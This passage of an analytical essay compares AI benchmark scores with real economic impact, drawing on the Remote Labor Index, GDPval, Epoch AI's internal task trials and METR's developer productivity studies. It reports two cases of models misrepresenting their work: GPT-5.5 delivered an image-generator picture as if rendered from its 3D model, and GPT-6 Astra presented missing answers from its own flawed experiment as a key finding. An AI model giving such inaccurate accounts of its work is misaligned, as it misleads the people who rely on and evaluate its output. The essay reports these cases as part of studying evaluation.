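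In this case, the measured scoring error grew as models improved. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how this happens. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the project in the right software, which AI agents still do poorly.

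### Professional tasks, old and new

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives a much more favorable picture of the same period. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals and that the economic effects of AI remained muted. The same model completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets or slides, while many of the index's freelance projects require a model to operate design software and judge what it sees.

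Because 220 GDPval tasks are public, developers can also prepare for them. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks and training data to AI developers, made an extended version of the benchmark and scored five recent models on both:

| Model | Public tasks | Extended version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
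| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

These are Mercor's own scores, not the rate at which experts preferred the model's work. If the extended tasks are harder, all five models should do worse on them, but that alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 went from last place on the public tasks to first on the extended ones. Opus 5 led it by seven points on the public tasks and trailed it by 2.4 on the extended ones. The other four models may have trained on more material resembling the public tasks. The public tasks may also have become too easy to separate strong models, or the extended ones may need skills in which Fable 5 is unusually good. The freelance results fit the extended ranking, since Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects there as Opus 4.8.

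### One employer's tasks

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and running pilot experiments. They judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would still have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

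In its pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and produced a table, but only someone who understood its purpose could see that the result was worthless. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it produced a chart with more information than a reader could take in.

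The results leave out the one clear success, which was making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Removing tasks as models master them keeps the test useful, but it also makes it less surprising that models fail all the remaining tasks.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models. None met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 was eight points above Fable 5.1 on that index, more than half a year's progress at the recent rate. That gain wasn't enough to hand over another task, but the newer models may still have been better at the work, because a pass-or-fail verdict can hide a lot of improvement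 below the passing standard.

### Developers with and without AI

The tests above measure whether a model can do a job by itself, but a randomized trial can measure whether it helps a person do the job. METR ran one in early 2025 and published it that July as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

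The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but this gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to be careful with both favorable and unfavorable impressions from users of newer tools.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include zero.

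The estimates are probably too low, because the trial missed some of the tasks and people that AI probably helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part at all. METR decided to redesign the trial as a result. The change from a measured slowdown to a likely speed-up is consistent with a real gain in ability. However, METR found separately that maintainers would reject many AI repairs that pass tests, which suggests that much of the work still needs a person.

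### Missing ability or slow adoption

Models do very well on tests but have had little economic effect. Patel argued in December 2025 that this was because they lacked abilities that most jobs require, above all the ability to learn while working. Patel described a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training an image classifier for this would be easy. Patel replied that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides and then another for the next small task, whereas a human assistant would learn from a few corrections.

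The rival explanation is that useful technology takes time to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), using the electrification of factories as an example. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor brought little benefit. The big gains came decades later, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work. On this view, companies today would have to change procedures, responsibilities and software before they could benefit much from even a very capable model.

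Patel calls this explanation "cope". Borrowing an argument from Steven Byrnes, he notes that skilled immigrants find work without waiting for the economy to reorganize. A model with a good employee's abilities should spread even faster, since it could read a company's documents in minutes and every copy would be as reliable as the one the company had already tried.

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

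| Situation | If models lack ability | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A willing employer supplies the files and tools | The work still falls short | The work is good enough to use |
| A model reaches the human standard on a task | Employers hand the task over quickly | Employers take years to hand it over |
| Models stop improving | Economic effects soon level off | Effects keep growing for years |

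The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Patel on the first point. Epoch AI was willing to give the models work and had every reason to know how to use them, but the work they produced fell short. The Remote Labor Index also removes most obstacles to adoption, yet the best model failed on 84% of projects. In July, Epoch AI reported little evidence that models learned from experience, the ability Patel considers most important, when they played a complex board game repeatedly.

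The second point has only one small example. Epoch AI began to automate basic charts as soon as a model could make them. An AI research group is not a typical employer, and a hospital or a bank would probably automate such work more slowly. The third point cannot be tested while models keep improving.

Near-daily use of AI also more than doubled, according to data Epoch AI published in October. People may have been catching up with what models could already do, or better models may have given them a reason to start. Both could be true, with slow adoption limiting use for tasks that models do well and missing ability limiting it for the rest.

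Partial success may also be worth very little, which would produce a delay even with eager employers. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and a failed attempt is useless. Trying the AI first then takes an average of

2 + 10(1 − *p*) hours

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. At 2.5%, the success rate of the best agent when the Remote Labor Index came out, that is 11.8 hours. At Fable 5's 15.8% it is 10.4 hours, still worse than not using AI. At 30% it is nine. In this example, a sixfold rise in the success rate saves nobody any time, and all the savings come after the rate passes 20%. People can often repair a failed attempt, which lowers that threshold, but Hong and colleagues give much the same reason for expecting larger economic effects as models reach the human standard on more tasks.

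Despite his criticism, Patel expects that by 2030 models will have made significant progress in learning on the job and will bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but will not have automated all office work.

### Work that is easy to check

Sutskever's explanation, that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with evaluations in mind, would lead one to expect the fastest progress where a program can grade the result. At first sight the figures agree:

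| Test | Who or what checks the work | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program | 13% (late 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | 2.5% (late 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Percentages are a poor way to compare speeds of progress, though, because scores rise slowly near the bottom of the scale. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can roughly correct for this. On its curve, a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% requires capability to increase by 2.0/*α*, where *α* is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 2, as in the earlier worked example, that is 1.0 units, or almost two years of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year. Nobody has published the slope for the Remote Labor Index, and the better harness accounts for some of the increase, but the low scores are compatible with fast progress from a much lower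 starting point.

The evidence that models perform better on easily checked work than on open-ended work is stronger than the evidence that they improve faster at it. In Epoch AI's tests, models did better at programming and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples or exercising judgment. Ease of checking may not fully explain this gap, because open-ended work also tends to require seeing a layout accurately, using graphical software and knowing what a particular client wants. The Center for AI Safety identifies computer use as a special weakness of current agents, and developers have begun to train for it directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. A jump in freelance automation rates as these skills improve would mean that difficulty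 with the software was a large part of the problem. Otherwise, models are more likely to be lacking judgment, for which nobody has yet built a reliable grader.
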